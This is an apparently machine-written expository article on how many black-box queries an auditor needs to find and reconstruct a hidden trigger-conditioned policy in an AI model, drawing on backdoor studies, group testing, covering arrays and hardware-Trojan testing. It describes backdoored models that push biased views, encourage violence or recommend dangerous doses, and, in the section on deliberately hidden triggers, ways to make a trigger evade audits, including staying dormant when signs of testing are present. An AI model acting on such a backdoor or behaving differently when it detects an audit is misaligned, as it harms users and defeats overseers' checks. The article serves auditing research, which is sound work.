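# How many queries an auditor needs to find a hidden conditional policy in an AI model

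## Hidden conditional policies and what an auditor may ask

A hidden conditional policy is a rule that makes an AI model behave normally on nearly every input and differently on the few that meet a condition the auditor does not know. The condition is the policy's trigger, and an input that meets it is a triggering input. A policy that someone planted on purpose is a backdoor. Here, an auditor is anyone who examines a model to find out how it behaves, usually by submitting inputs and reading the answers. A model with a rare trigger can pass a long series of such tests. Learning theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much information it takes to identify an unknown rule, provides a way to count how many tests would be enough to find the policy.

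Researchers have built such models to study them. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, gave a language model extra training so that its answers lean towards redistribution only when the user both claims to hold a post in the US federal government and asks for a position on policy. A tenth of the training data concerned the backdoor, and about half of that was near misses, prompts that resemble the trigger but are paired with ordinary answers. The near misses train the model to shift its answers only when both conditions hold. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, used the same kind of contrast to train models that encourage a user towards violence or sabotage when the user holds extreme views and acting on them would help one particular politician. With a different politician, or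 without the extreme views, the behaviour almost never appears.

A model can acquire such a policy without anyone planting it. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The trained model gave no misaligned answers when a user complained of boredom on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the road trip was changed to a fishing trip.

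### The formal setup and a running example

Suppose a model that advises on medicines recommends a dangerous dose when the request concerns a sedative, the user claims to be a nurse, and nobody in the conversation mentions a doctor. These conditions depend on three features, which are yes-or-no properties of the input. Let x₁ be 1 if the request concerns a sedative and 0 if it does not, and define x₂ for "the user claims to be a nurse" and x₃ for "someone mentions a doctor" in the same way. The trigger is then "x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1 and x₃ = 0", and only one of the eight possible combinations of the features satisfies it.

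In general an input x is a list of n features, and the model's behaviour is

f(x) = unsafe if T(x) = 1, and safe if T(x) = 0.

T is the trigger written as a function, here a conjunction of k literals. Each literal requires one feature to be either present or absent, and the conjunction holds only when all k literals hold. The other n − k features do not affect T, but the auditor does not know which ones they are.

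In the running example, n = 100 and k = 10. The auditor knows that the trigger, if there is one, is a conjunction of ten literals over a list of 100 features, and knows nothing else about it. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs, about 1.3 × 10³⁰. A triggering input must have the right values on ten features and may have any values on the other 90, so 2⁹⁰ inputs are triggering, or 1 in 1,024. There are about 1.7 × 10¹³ ways to choose ten features out of 100, and for each choice there are 2¹⁰ ways to require the features to be present or absent. Multiplying these gives roughly 1.8 × 10¹⁶ candidate triggers.

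The trigger density, the share of inputs that meet the trigger, is 1 in 1,024 when inputs are uniform, meaning that each feature is present or absent with equal chance and independently of the rest. If all ten literals require a feature to be present, and each of those features appears independently in one request out of ten, the density falls to one in ten billion. If each appears in nine requests out of ten, it rises to about 35%. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) models this difference formally, with one trigger probability under testing and a larger one in deployment. The difference can arise without malice, as in the paper's example of a self-driving car whose test data contain little snow and which is sold to someone who drives only in a snowy region.

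A ten-literal trigger has many more conditions than most accidental faults. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) cites earlier work finding that software failures typically involve one or two parameters and generally fewer than six. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026), a comparison script looks for flawed subgroups of patients among conjunctions of one to three conditions, using thresholds to turn continuous measurements into yes-or-no features. With k = 2, the trigger fires on 1 in 4 uniformly drawn inputs, so a modest test set would hit it many times. The larger value suits an adversary, who can choose k to make the search hard. The two trained conjunctions described above have only two parts each, so they don't show whether a model can reliably learn a ten-part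 trigger.

### What the encoding assumes

The setup makes the auditor's task easier, partly because it assumes that the list of features contains the right ones. In *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors*, Wang and Mannby (2026) trained a model to write vulnerable code when its prompt implies that the output will enter a system of several cooperating AI agents. The model did so in nearly all of 108 trials with such prompts, and in none of 108 trials where the prompt described a single agent but was full of multi-agent jargon. An auditor whose features were words and phrases would have varied the wrong things, because the relevant feature was a fact about the situation that the prompt described.

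The auditor must also be able to write an input with any combination of features. Angluin (1988) warned in *Queries and Concept Learning* that this can be difficult. A learning program studying X-rays of possible tumours may decide which features matter and still find it hard to produce a simulated X-ray that has them. Text with chosen features is easier to produce, but some features exclude each other (a user cannot be both a child and a retired surgeon) and others are hard to set up. For example, Wang and Mannby described a multi-agent system in the prompt but did not test whether a live one would trigger the hidden policy.

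Finally, the formula for f gives each input one answer, which the auditor can recognise as safe or unsafe. But Lamerton and Roger's models show the hidden behaviour in about 70% of the conversations that meet the trigger. Recognition can fail too. Wang and Mannby ran a general-purpose security scanner over the multi-agent outputs, and it flagged about two thirds of them, while checks written for the specific vulnerabilities caught nearly all. Haselhorst and colleagues also point out that the auditor of a finished model typically knows neither the trigger nor the behaviour it sets off.

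Knowledge can also make the problem smaller. Lamerton and Roger tested auditors at five levels of knowledge, from knowing only that hidden objectives exist to knowing the full trigger and its beneficiary. In the running example, an auditor who knows five of the ten literals can fix those five features in every test. The density among the remaining inputs is then 1 in 32.

### Five tasks

"Does this model have a hidden policy?" is only one of the things an auditor may want to know. There are five tasks here, and they can differ greatly in cost:

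1. Decide whether any trigger exists.
2. Find one triggering input.
3. Recover the whole rule.
4. Bound how often the rule fires.
5. Judge whether a single given input is triggering.

An auditor can prove that a trigger exists by finding one input that activates it, but proving by testing that none exists requires a set of inputs that includes at least one trigger for every candidate rule. Bshouty's survey *Exact Learning from an Honest Teacher That Answers Membership Queries* (2017) treats this as "zero testing", which means deciding whether an unknown function is 0 everywhere.

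An auditor who recovers the rule T can also answer the other questions, because they can write triggering inputs at will, check any given input against T, and compute T's density under any known distribution. But the auditor may not need to recover T. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) describes an auditor who keeps a list of all the rules consistent with the answers so far and stops as soon as the conclusion about the property in question is the same under every remaining rule, which can happen while many rules remain.

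A bound on how often a model misbehaves can still allow many unsafe answers. The model in the running example misbehaves on fewer than 1 in 1,000 uniform inputs, but if it received a million such inputs a day, it would give nearly a thousand unsafe answers.

To judge one input, the auditor can submit it and read the answer. Judging is hard when an unsafe answer looks like a safe one, as subtly vulnerable code does, or when someone needs the verdict before the model acts.

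A small experiment by Wang and Mannby shows why detecting a hidden policy should be treated separately from identifying its trigger. They gave an AI auditor ten random samples, each of 36 unlabelled outputs, from their altered model, and did the same with a clean model. When asked whether a hidden policy was present, the auditor said yes in all ten runs on the altered model and in nine of ten on the clean one. It named the correct trigger in nine runs on the altered model and in none on the clean one. Its "yes" answers therefore barely distinguished the altered model from the clean one, whereas anyone can test a named trigger. The experiment is weak evidence about error rates because it used only one model of each kind. The samples also already contained triggering inputs, so the auditor did not have to find any.

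Some questions fall outside all five tasks. Yadav and colleagues call a property testable if any two models that give the same output on every input must either both have the property or both lack it. The existence of a trigger is testable, but whether someone put it there deliberately is not, because an accident of training and an act of sabotage could produce the same answers to every input.

### Membership and equivalence queries

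In Angluin's framework, the auditor may make two kinds of query. In a membership query, the auditor picks an input and sees the model's answer, as in ordinary testing. In an equivalence query, the auditor proposes a complete rule and either learns that it is right or receives a counterexample, which is an input where the rule's output differs from the model's. The auditor cannot choose which counterexample it receives, so a sound method must work with any of them.

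A single equivalence query would expose a hidden policy if someone could answer it. The auditor would propose the rule "this model is always safe", and if the rule were wrong, the counterexample returned would be an input that triggers the policy. But nobody can answer such a query about a real model without already knowing the trigger. Angluin's practical substitute is to test the proposed rule on randomly drawn inputs and accept it if none of them contradicts it.

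Exact learning requires a rule that agrees with the target on every input. The substitute guarantees only PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, a weaker criterion that Angluin takes from Leslie Valiant. Under PAC learning, with probability at least 1 − δ, the auditor's rule must err on at most a share ε of inputs drawn from some distribution. If ε is 1% and inputs are drawn uniformly, an auditor could meet this criterion in the running example and still miss the policy entirely, because the rule "always safe" errs on less than 0.1% of inputs.

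The number of queries needed also depends on when the auditor chooses them. An adaptive auditor chooses each query based on earlier answers, while a non-adaptive auditor fixes the whole list in advance, as a standard benchmark does, and can run all the queries at once. Bshouty describes methods between these two, which work in a set number of rounds and fix all the queries in each round together.

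### Kinds of guarantee

A worst-case guarantee covers every rule in the class. *Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022), which studies how a regulator might measure bias in a company's model, explains the guarantee as a game. The auditor plays against an opponent who has not settled on a rule. The opponent answers each query as unhelpfully as possible, but at least one rule in the class must still fit all the answers. If the auditor can always succeed within N queries against this opponent, N queries are enough for any rule in the class.

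Randomised auditors choose some queries at random. The probabilities in their guarantees come from those random choices, so the guarantees do not depend on assumptions about which triggers are likely. A Monte Carlo method has a limited running time and gives a wrong result with a small probability δ. A Las Vegas method is always right, but the number of queries it needs varies from run to run and is therefore stated as an average.

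Yadav and colleagues use a definition for yes-or-no verdicts that also works well for triggers. Their auditor must say yes with probability at least 1 − δ when the property's score exceeds ε, and must always say no when the score is zero. The definition guarantees nothing for scores above zero that don't exceed ε. If the score is the trigger density and ε = 1/500, the running example falls in this range, so the auditor may give either answer.

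### Access, queries and computation

All of this assumes black-box access, in which the auditor can only submit inputs and read outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also read the model's weights (the numbers set by training) and its internal activations (the values it computes on the way to an answer). In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) include the right to retrain the model in white-box access. They describe grey-box access, such as a view of output probabilities, as a range between the two, and they call access to materials such as training data and documentation "outside-the-box". They argue that there are so many possible inputs that black-box auditors have to guess which ones matter, which makes such audits unreliable for finding backdoors.

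Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that black-box access is the least an auditor should have. It exposes no trade secrets, works the same way whatever is inside the model, and yields evidence that is clearly attributable to the system under audit. They accept that it is not always sufficient, so their disagreement with Casper and colleagues is smaller than the titles suggest. Query counts can help settle how much a black-box auditor can find and how much effort that takes.

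Those counts don't measure how much computation an auditor needs. Query complexity is the number of queries the best method needs, however much it computes between them; Bshouty defines it for a learner "with unlimited computational power". A method that needs few queries can still require an enormous amount of computation. Yan and Zhang give a deterministic auditor that no other deterministic auditor can beat on worst-case queries. Before each query, it considers every input it might submit, works out how many more queries it would need after the less helpful answer, and picks the input for which that number is smallest. In the running example, this would mean looking ahead over 2¹⁰⁰ inputs and 1.8 × 10¹⁶ rules, which no computer can do. Yan and Zhang call this auditor computationally intractable and offer a randomised one that is more practical and needs only moderately more queries.

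A limit on queries holds against any black-box auditor, even one with unlimited computing power. One such limit is the number of queries needed to find a first triggering input, which grows exponentially with k. A limit on computation depends on some problem being too hard to solve in practice, and the known constructions of backdoors that no efficient auditor can detect rely on hard problems from cryptography. The difference matters most when an auditor gains access to the weights, because the auditor can then run the model privately as often as time allows, and computation is the only limit left.

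## Finding a first input that triggers the policy

Until an auditor submits a triggering input, a model with a hidden policy answers exactly as a model without one would. The number of queries needed to find a first triggering input depends mostly on k, the number of literals in the trigger, and roughly doubles with each added literal. It depends much less on the length of the feature list.

### A trigger that only one input meets

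In the hardest case, the trigger has a literal for every feature, so k = n and only one of the 2ⁿ inputs meets it. Angluin proved that, in the worst case, an auditor can then do no better than try the inputs one by one. In the proof, the auditor faces an opponent who, as in Yan and Zhang's game, has not settled on a rule. The opponent starts with a list of all 2ⁿ inputs as candidates for the trigger. Each time the auditor submits an input, the opponent answers "safe" and crosses it off. Every remaining candidate is consistent with the answers so far, and each query removes at most one. An auditor who knows that a trigger exists can identify it only when one candidate is left, which takes 2ⁿ − 1 queries. An auditor who doesn't know whether one exists has to try the last input too. With 100 features and a billion queries a second, trying every input would take about 40 trillion years.

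Guessing complete rules doesn't help either. If the auditor proposes that the policy fires on only one particular input, the opponent says no, which again rules out only one candidate. The only useful proposal would be "always safe", but as noted earlier, nobody can check that on a real model.

*Negative Results for Equivalence Queries* (Angluin, 1990) mentions a related argument about passwords from Angluin's 1982 work. It concerns finite automata, machines that read a string one symbol at a time and then accept or reject it. An automaton that accepts a single password of n binary digits needs only n + 2 states: n + 1 to count the correct digits so far, and one for strings that can no longer match. There are 2ⁿ such automata, one for each password, and every wrong guess gets the same rejection, however many of its digits are correct. An auditor who can only submit strings may therefore need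 about 2ⁿ guesses to find a rule this small, even after learning how many states the machine has.

### Universal sets and the bound for k literals

A trigger with fewer literals is easier to find because each query tests a larger share of the candidates. For any k features, an input has one pattern of values, so it meets exactly one of the 2ᵏ possible triggers on those features. In the running example, where n = 100 and k = 10, every input meets 1 in 1,024 of the 1.8 × 10¹⁶ candidate triggers, so the auditor needs at least 1,024 inputs to test them all.

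To be certain of meeting every candidate, the auditor needs a universal set, which is a set of inputs in which every choice of k features shows all 2ᵏ patterns of values. Simos, Kuhn and colleagues (2018), in *Combinatorial Security Testing Course*, give a small example with three features and k = 2:

| Input | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 |
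| D | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In these four inputs, any two feature columns contain 00, 01, 10 and 11, so each of the twelve possible two-literal triggers over three features fires on at least one input.

Bshouty and Costa (2017), in *Exact Learning of Juntas from Membership Queries*, sketch the proof that the auditor needs a universal set, meaning queries that together show every pattern on every choice of k features. Suppose every answer is "safe". If the queries don't form a universal set, some pattern on some k features has not been tested. A trigger that requires exactly this pattern fits the answers as well as the rule "always safe" does, so the auditor cannot tell which is true. If the queries do form a universal set, every k-literal trigger would have fired on at least one of them, so the "safe" answers prove that the model has no such trigger.

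The proof also covers adaptive auditors, because as long as every answer is "safe", a deterministic auditor could have planned all its queries in advance. Adapting helps only after the first hit, when the auditor can alter the triggering input and see which changes switch the behaviour off.

The smallest universal set has at least on the order of 2ᵏ log n inputs and at most on the order of k 2ᵏ log n. The case k = 2 shows why the lower bound includes log n. If two features had the same value in every input, the auditor would never see one present and the other absent, so all n columns must differ. N inputs allow only 2ᴺ different columns, so N must be at least log₂ n. For a larger k, the inputs can be grouped by their pattern on k − 2 of the features. This gives 2ᵏ⁻² groups, and each must contain all four patterns for every pair of the remaining n − k + 2 features. By the argument for k =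 2, each group needs at least log₂(n − k + 2) inputs. In the running example, there are 256 groups of at least seven inputs, or at least 1,792 inputs in all. *An improved Lower Bound for Local Failover in Directed Networks* (2026), which applies the same mathematics to failures in computer networks, quotes a bound of almost the same form.

The upper bound comes from drawing inputs at random, with each feature present or absent with equal chance. One random input misses a given trigger with probability 1 − 2⁻ᵏ, and m of them all miss it with probability (1 − 2⁻ᵏ)ᵐ. The number of candidate triggers is C(n,k) × 2ᵏ, where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of n. The union bound, a basic rule of probability, states that the chance of at least one of several events is no larger than the sum of their separate chances. Hence

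P(some trigger escapes all m inputs) ≤ C(n,k) × 2ᵏ × (1 − 2⁻ᵏ)ᵐ.

When the right-hand side is below 1, at least one universal set of m inputs must exist. In the running example, this happens at about 38,300 inputs. At about 43,000, the right-hand side is 1%, so that many random inputs have at least a 99% chance of including a match for every ten-literal trigger over the 100 features.

The argument doesn't guarantee that any particular list is universal, and constructing a universal one can be slow. Bshouty and Costa report a method that produces a list of size k 2ᵏ log n, but its number of steps grows like n raised to a multiple of k. With n = 100 and k = 10, nᵏ alone is 10²⁰. Faster methods produce larger lists.

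### Random queries against one fixed trigger

The opponent in the proof can keep changing the trigger, but the trigger in a finished model stays the same throughout an audit. An auditor who draws inputs at random only needs to meet that one trigger. After q queries the chance of having done so is 1 − (1 − 2⁻ᵏ)^q, which reaches 99% when

q = ln(0.01) / ln(1 − 2⁻ᵏ) ≈ 4.6 × 2ᵏ.

| Literals (k) | Trigger density | Random queries for a 99% chance | Time at 1,000 queries a second |
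|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 8 | 35 | under a second |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | about 4,700 | 5 seconds |
| 20 | 1 in 1 million | about 4.8 million | 80 minutes |
| 40 | 1 in 1.1 trillion | about 5 trillion | 160 years |

The first row is the medical example with the sedative, nurse and doctor. The formula doesn't contain n, because features outside the trigger don't affect whether a random input meets the trigger's conditions. An auditor with 100,000 features on the list needs no more random queries than one with 100, as long as the list includes the trigger's features and the auditor can set each feature independently.

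With ten literals, the auditor needs about 4,700 random inputs to catch one fixed trigger and about 43,000 to be similarly confident of catching every possible trigger. The smaller number is enough if the auditor draws the inputs after the attacker has chosen the trigger, because each possible trigger then has at most a 1% chance of being missed. But if the auditor publishes the 4,700 inputs as a standard test, they will miss roughly 1% of possible triggers, or about 180 trillion, and an attacker who sees the list can choose one of these. A published test is safe against such an attacker only if it is universal, meaning that it catches every possible trigger.

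Choosing queries more cleverly cannot remove the factor 2ᵏ, even if the auditor already knows which k features matter. Suppose the attacker picks the required pattern on those features uniformly at random from the 2ᵏ possibilities. If the auditor uses no randomness, the queries up to the first hit follow a sequence fixed in advance, because every earlier answer is "safe". The first q queries in that sequence test at most q different patterns, so they include the attacker's pattern with probability at most q/2ᵏ. A randomised auditor picks one such sequence at random, and since the bound holds for every sequence, it also holds for their average. Therefore, for any method the auditor uses, there is at least one pattern that q queries will find with probability at most q/2ᵏ.

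For ten literals and a 99% chance, this means at least 1,014 queries. An auditor who knows the features can reach this minimum by trying the 1,024 patterns in random order. Knowing the features lets the auditor avoid repeating patterns, which reduces the count from about 4,700 to about 1,000. Also knowing some of the required values, as in the earlier example, reduces it much more.

Bshouty and Costa's results show that adaptivity reduces the number of queries needed to learn a complete rule. A randomised auditor who fixes all queries in advance needs on the order of 2ᵏ log n of them to learn any rule that depends on k features. An adaptive one needs at least on the order of 2ᵏ + k log n, and Bshouty and Costa's algorithm comes close to this for a fixed chance of error. Both counts still grow exponentially with k. All these counts assume that a triggering input always produces a recognisably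 unsafe answer, and they rise if it does so only some of the time.

### When one query is enough

The exponential bound does not apply when every literal requires a feature to be present. An input with all n features present then meets the trigger whatever k is, so an auditor could test for all such triggers with a single query.

A similar shortcut works for electronic circuits. *On the Difficulty of Inserting Trojans in Reversible Computing Architectures* (2017) considers an attacker who adds a malicious gate to a type of circuit in which gates act when all their control lines carry a 1. A tester who doesn't know which control lines the added gate uses can still activate it by putting a 1 on every line. Because the gate may be anywhere in the circuit, the tester needs a pattern for each possible position, which is at most m + 1 input patterns for a circuit of m gates.

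The shortcut still partly works if the trigger contains a few literals that require absence. With 100 features, the auditor can submit the all-present input and then 100 variants, each with one feature removed. These 101 queries meet every trigger with at most one absence literal, however many presence literals it has. The auditor can also use random queries that include each feature more than half the time. If a trigger has nine presence literals and one absence literal, including each feature with probability 0.9 meets it with probability 0.9⁹ × 0.1, or about 1 in 26. A 99% chance of meeting the trigger then takes 117 queries instead of 4,700. If two of the ten literals require absence, the auditor needs 684 queries. If five do, the best choice is to include each feature half the time, which again takes 4,700. An attacker who expects this search can therefore defeat it by requiring the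 absence of several features.

Often no input can contain every feature, because some features exclude each other. For example, today's date cannot be both 1 May and 2 May, though a conversation can mention both, and a prompt cannot be entirely in French and entirely in Swahili. If a trigger requires one particular date in the year, one of 20 languages and one of 50 countries, each input can try only one of 365 × 20 × 50 = 365,000 combinations. Even though all three literals require something to be present, the auditor needs about 1.7 million random queries for a 99% chance of triggering the policy. When each of the k literals requires one of v mutually exclusive options, the factor 2ᵏ becomes vᵏ, so counting the literals greatly understates how hard the trigger is to find.

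### Covering arrays in software testing

Software engineers face the same problem when a program fails only under a certain combination of settings, and they also use universal sets, which they call covering arrays. *A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays* (Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues, 2011) defines a binary covering array of strength t as a table of zeros and ones in which any t columns contain all 2ᵗ possible sequences. This is a universal set with t in place of k, where each row is a test and each column is a setting. Simos and colleagues describe a system of 34 on-off switches, which has about 17 billion possible settings. If no failure depends on more than three switches, 33 tests are enough to expose every failure, and if none depends on more than four, 85 are enough. The union bound gives 81 and 210 for these cases, so a well-built array can be less than half the size that the random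 argument guarantees.

The method also works for settings with more than two values. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) consider a device with 20 inputs that can each take ten values, which allows 10²⁰ combinations. They estimate that about 20,000 tests would cover every combination of values on any four inputs. The minimum is 10,000 tests, and they expect the real number to be two or three times that.

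These savings depend on failures involving only a few settings. Kuhn and colleagues found evidence for this when they compared 329 error reports from a scientific data system under development at NASA with earlier studies of other software. In 109 recalls of medical devices, testing all pairs of settings would have revealed 97% of the flaws, and the most complex flaw required four conditions. In early versions of the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, more than 70% of the documented failures required only one or two conditions. No failure in the software they reviewed required more than six.

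Kuhn (2012) gives an example of a fault that depends on two conditions. A program has a branch that runs when a device's altitude setting is zero, and inside that branch is another that runs when the flow volume is below 2.2 litres per minute. A mistake in the inner branch makes the device fail only when both conditions hold. An accidental fault with ten conditions would typically require a mistake inside many more nested branches, which programmers have less reason to write.

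The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls this pattern the interaction rule. *Faster Location in Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2023) summarises evidence that tests of all pairs find about half of faults and tests of all six-way combinations find over 99%. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* warns that even tests of all six-way combinations are not guaranteed to find every defect.

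Failure reports may make faults look simpler than they are. A fault enters a database only after someone has run into it and worked out its cause, and a fault with many conditions may never occur in normal use. Among the medical recalls, only 109 of 342 reports contained enough detail to count the conditions. NIST has a partial answer. Several studies compared combinatorial tests with exhaustive ones and found that four-way to six-way coverage caught every fault. But exhaustive testing is possible only for systems with few enough settings, so those studies cannot rule out more complicated faults in larger systems.

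*An Evaluation of Monte Carlo-Based Hyper-Heuristic for Interaction Testing (2020)* reports results that fit the rule badly. On train control software, tests of all pairs found on average 52% of the injected faults, and tests of all four-way combinations found only 60%. The paper suggests that faults may involve more factors than previously thought, and that tests might do better if they accounted for timing and the system's state. Kuhn and colleagues had warned that the method might work less well for software whose behaviour depends on sequences of events. A chat model's behaviour can similarly depend on the order of earlier messages, and a covering array will catch this only if the feature list describes that order.

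For policies that arise by accident, the software evidence gives some reason to start with small k. For example, after GPT-4o was trained on fish recipes, a single change from a road trip to a fishing trip was enough to produce misaligned answers. A list of about 1,900 random inputs has at least a 99% chance of covering every trigger of up to six literals over 100 features. The same list has an 84% chance of matching a given ten-literal trigger, but only about a 0.2% chance of matching one with twenty literals. However, the interaction rule may not hold for neural networks, because they don't contain nested branches written by a programmer.

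### Triggers that someone hides on purpose

An attacker has a strong incentive to break the interaction rule. The closest engineering parallel is the hardware Trojan, a malicious change to a chip that stays inactive until a rare condition occurs. *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs* (2025) describes typical triggers as low-probability events inside the chip, such as a counter reaching a very high value. Ordinary programming faults are often easy to trigger because nobody tried to hide them, but a Trojan's designer chooses a condition that routine tests are unlikely to produce.

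Voyiatzis, Stefanidis and Kitsos tested covering arrays against such triggers in *Efficient Triggering of Trojan Hardware Logic*. They simulated an encryption module with hidden logic that switched it between encryption and decryption when a certain pattern appeared on up to eight of the 128 input bits. An attacker can choose from about 366 trillion eight-bit triggers and build one with only a handful of logic gates. A covering array of 11 tests contained every pattern on any two bits, while six bits took 720 tests and eight took 17,544. The Trojan fired whenever the array contained every pattern on at least as many bits as the trigger used. The 720-test array also set off every eight-bit Trojan they tried, usually several times, although it wasn't guaranteed to.

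Random tests did about as well as the covering array on the individual Trojans. On one eight-bit trigger, 17,544 random tests produced 71 activations and the covering array produced 67. The formula for trigger density predicts 17,544/256, or about 69. However, a list of 720 random tests missed about 4.3 million of the 347 billion six-bit patterns, close to the 4.1 million the formula predicts. Voyiatzis and colleagues could not count the missed patterns for larger k because there were too many patterns to enumerate. The same problem would make it hard for an auditor to check that a long random list was universal.

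For eight bits, their covering array was larger than necessary. The union bound shows that a universal set of about 8,600 inputs exists, less than half the size of theirs, and that about 9,700 random inputs would have a 99% chance of being universal. *Upper bounds on the size of covering arrays* (2016) describes the same pattern in systems with many factors, where efficient construction methods can produce larger arrays than those that probabilistic arguments guarantee exist. An auditor looking for long triggers may therefore do better with random inputs, unless they need certainty.

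These tests work only if the attacker uses just a few bits. Voyiatzis and colleagues justify this assumption by arguing that a more complex trigger requires more gates and connections, which conventional design tools can detect. A poster on the same approach from SBA Research (2022) also limits the method to triggers below an "undetectability level" and leaves longer ones to established hardware tests. If attackers can build triggers from signals inside the chip, the search can grow much larger. *DETERRENT* (2022) gives an example in which a defender needs up to 20 million test patterns to guarantee activation, because they don't know which rarely active signals make up the trigger.

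Counting extra gates has no obvious equivalent for a language model, where the main limit on k may instead be whether training can reliably teach the model a long condition. The attacker may also be able to use a password instead of a long list of separate features. A password of eight random letters has 26⁸, or about 209 billion, possible values, so finding it by random guessing would be nearly as hard as finding a 38-literal trigger.

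Attackers can also make a trigger depend on whether a test is taking place. Voyiatzis and colleagues note that when designers add signals to make a chip easier to test, a Trojan can use those signals to stay inactive during testing. Software authors use the same technique against systems that analyse malware. For a language model, the equivalent would be a literal that requires signs of an audit to be absent. A universal set must contain inputs with each feature present and inputs with it absent. If every query carries some sign of testing, the auditor misses half of the patterns involving that feature, and more queries of the same kind will never find a trigger that requires its absence.

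## Recovering the full rule from one triggering input

Once an auditor has one triggering input, finding the rest of the rule takes few queries. The input already meets all k literals, so the auditor only has to work out which of its features matter. In the running example, with 100 features and ten literals, this takes at most 100 queries, whereas finding the triggering input by random search takes about 4,700.

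### Flipping one feature at a time

The simplest method is to submit n variants of the triggering input, each with a different feature flipped from present to absent or the reverse. The model answers safely only if the flipped feature belongs to the trigger, because one literal then fails. The k flips that stop the unsafe behaviour therefore identify the k features in the trigger, and the values of those features in the original input show whether each literal requires presence or absence.

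Suppose the medical model recommends a dangerous dose when a self-described nurse asks about a sedative on a Monday and nobody mentions a doctor. The model gives a safe answer if the auditor removes the claim to be a nurse, changes the drug or adds a mention of a doctor. Changing the day makes no difference, so the day is not part of the trigger.

The auditor doesn't need to know k to use this method, and can run all n queries at once. In *The Query Complexity of Certification*, Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2022) trace a closely related method to Angluin, who adapted it from Valiant. They also prove that any method in which each query differs from an earlier one by a single feature needs on the order of n queries, even if the trigger has only one literal. To use far fewer, the auditor has to flip many features in a single query.

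### Pooled blood tests

The mathematics of group testing began during the Second World War, when the US was testing every man called up for military service for syphilis. Dorfman (1943), in *The Detection of Defective Members of Large Populations*, proposed mixing blood samples from several men and testing the mixture. If the result was negative, the whole group was clear, and if it was positive, the laboratory would retest each man. With 1% of men infected, groups of 11 would need only about 20% as many tests as individual testing. With 15% infected, the best group size would still need 72% as many, and with 30% infected it would save almost no tests.

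This is now called group testing, and it matches the auditor's problem exactly. Features correspond to soldiers, features in the trigger to infected soldiers, and flipping a block of features to mixing blood samples. A mixture tests positive exactly when it contains an infected sample, and the model gives a safe answer exactly when the flipped block contains a feature from the trigger, so a safe answer corresponds to a positive test. Bshouty explains that in learning theory, group testing means learning an "or" of unknown variables. A conjunction fits because it fails when its first literal fails, or its second, and so on.

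Dorfman named two conditions for the method to be worthwhile: infection must be rare, and testing a group must be easier than testing its members separately. The auditor meets the second condition because flipping 50 features takes one query, the same as flipping one.

### Finding the literals by halving

Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett (2019), in *Group Testing*, describe a method called binary splitting, which repeatedly halves a block known to contain what the tester is looking for. Suppose there are eight features and the trigger is "x₃ = 1 and x₆ = 0". The auditor knows only that the input 10110010 is triggering, and starts each query from that input:

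| Query | Features flipped | Input submitted | Answer | What the auditor learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–4 | 01000010 | safe | 1–4 contain a trigger feature |
| 2 | 1–2 | 01110010 | unsafe | 1 and 2 don't matter, so 3 or 4 does |
| 3 | 3 | 10010010 | safe | 3 is in the trigger |
| 4 | 4–8 | 10101101 | safe | 4–8 contain another trigger feature |
| 5 | 4–5 | 10101010 | unsafe | 4 and 5 don't matter, so one of 6–8 does |
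| 6 | 6 | 10110110 | safe | 6 is in the trigger |
| 7 | 7–8 | 10110001 | unsafe | no others remain |

In the original input, x₃ is 1 and x₆ is 0, which gives the full rule. An auditor who knew that k = 2 could skip queries 4 and 7 and finish in five. Other pairs of features can take six.

Finding each literal takes at most log₂ n queries, rounded up, so the total is about k log₂ n. In the running example, each of the ten literals takes at most seven queries, for a total of at most 70. If the auditor doesn't know k, checking after each discovery whether any literals remain adds at most ten more queries.

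No method can get far below this. There are C(100,10), or about 1.7 × 10¹³, possible sets of ten features, and each needs its own sequence of answers. Since q yes-or-no answers can form at most 2^q sequences, the auditor needs at least log₂ C(100,10) queries, or 44 after rounding up. An auditor who stops at 40 queries and guesses has at most about a 6% chance of success, according to the bound 2^q / C(n,k) given by Aldridge and colleagues. The same kind of argument shows that an auditor needs at least 27 queries to guarantee a shortlist of 20 features that includes all ten in the trigger.

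Halving becomes much more valuable as the feature list grows. The table gives the largest number of queries each method can need for ten literals, assuming the auditor knows k:

| Method | 100 features | 10,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| Flip each feature separately | 100 | 10,000 |
| Dorfman's two rounds (groups of 4 or 32) | 65 | 633 |
| Repeated halving | 70 | 140 |
| Split into ten blocks, then halve within each | 60 | 120 |
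| Minimum for any method | 44 | 112 |

With 100 features, Dorfman's scheme needs slightly fewer queries than repeated halving in the worst case. It also takes only two rounds, whereas each query in halving depends on the previous answer. Flipping each feature separately takes one round. An auditor who can run many queries in parallel may therefore have little reason to use halving until the list of features is much longer.

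### The cost of both stages together

Finding a first triggering input with 99% probability takes about 4.6 × 2ᵏ random queries, and recovering the rule from it takes about k log₂ n more. In the running example, the first stage takes about 4,700 queries and the second takes 70, which is less than 2% of the total. With three literals, the stages are closer in size, at 35 and 21 queries. With 20 literals, the first stage takes about 4.8 million queries and the second at most 100, because flipping each feature separately then takes fewer queries than halving.

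Bshouty and Costa prove a lower bound with the same two parts, 2ᵏ + k log n, for juntas, which are rules that depend on at most k of the n features. Their algorithm uses on the order of 2ᵏ log(1/δ) + k log n queries, where δ, the chance of failure, is at most 1/k.

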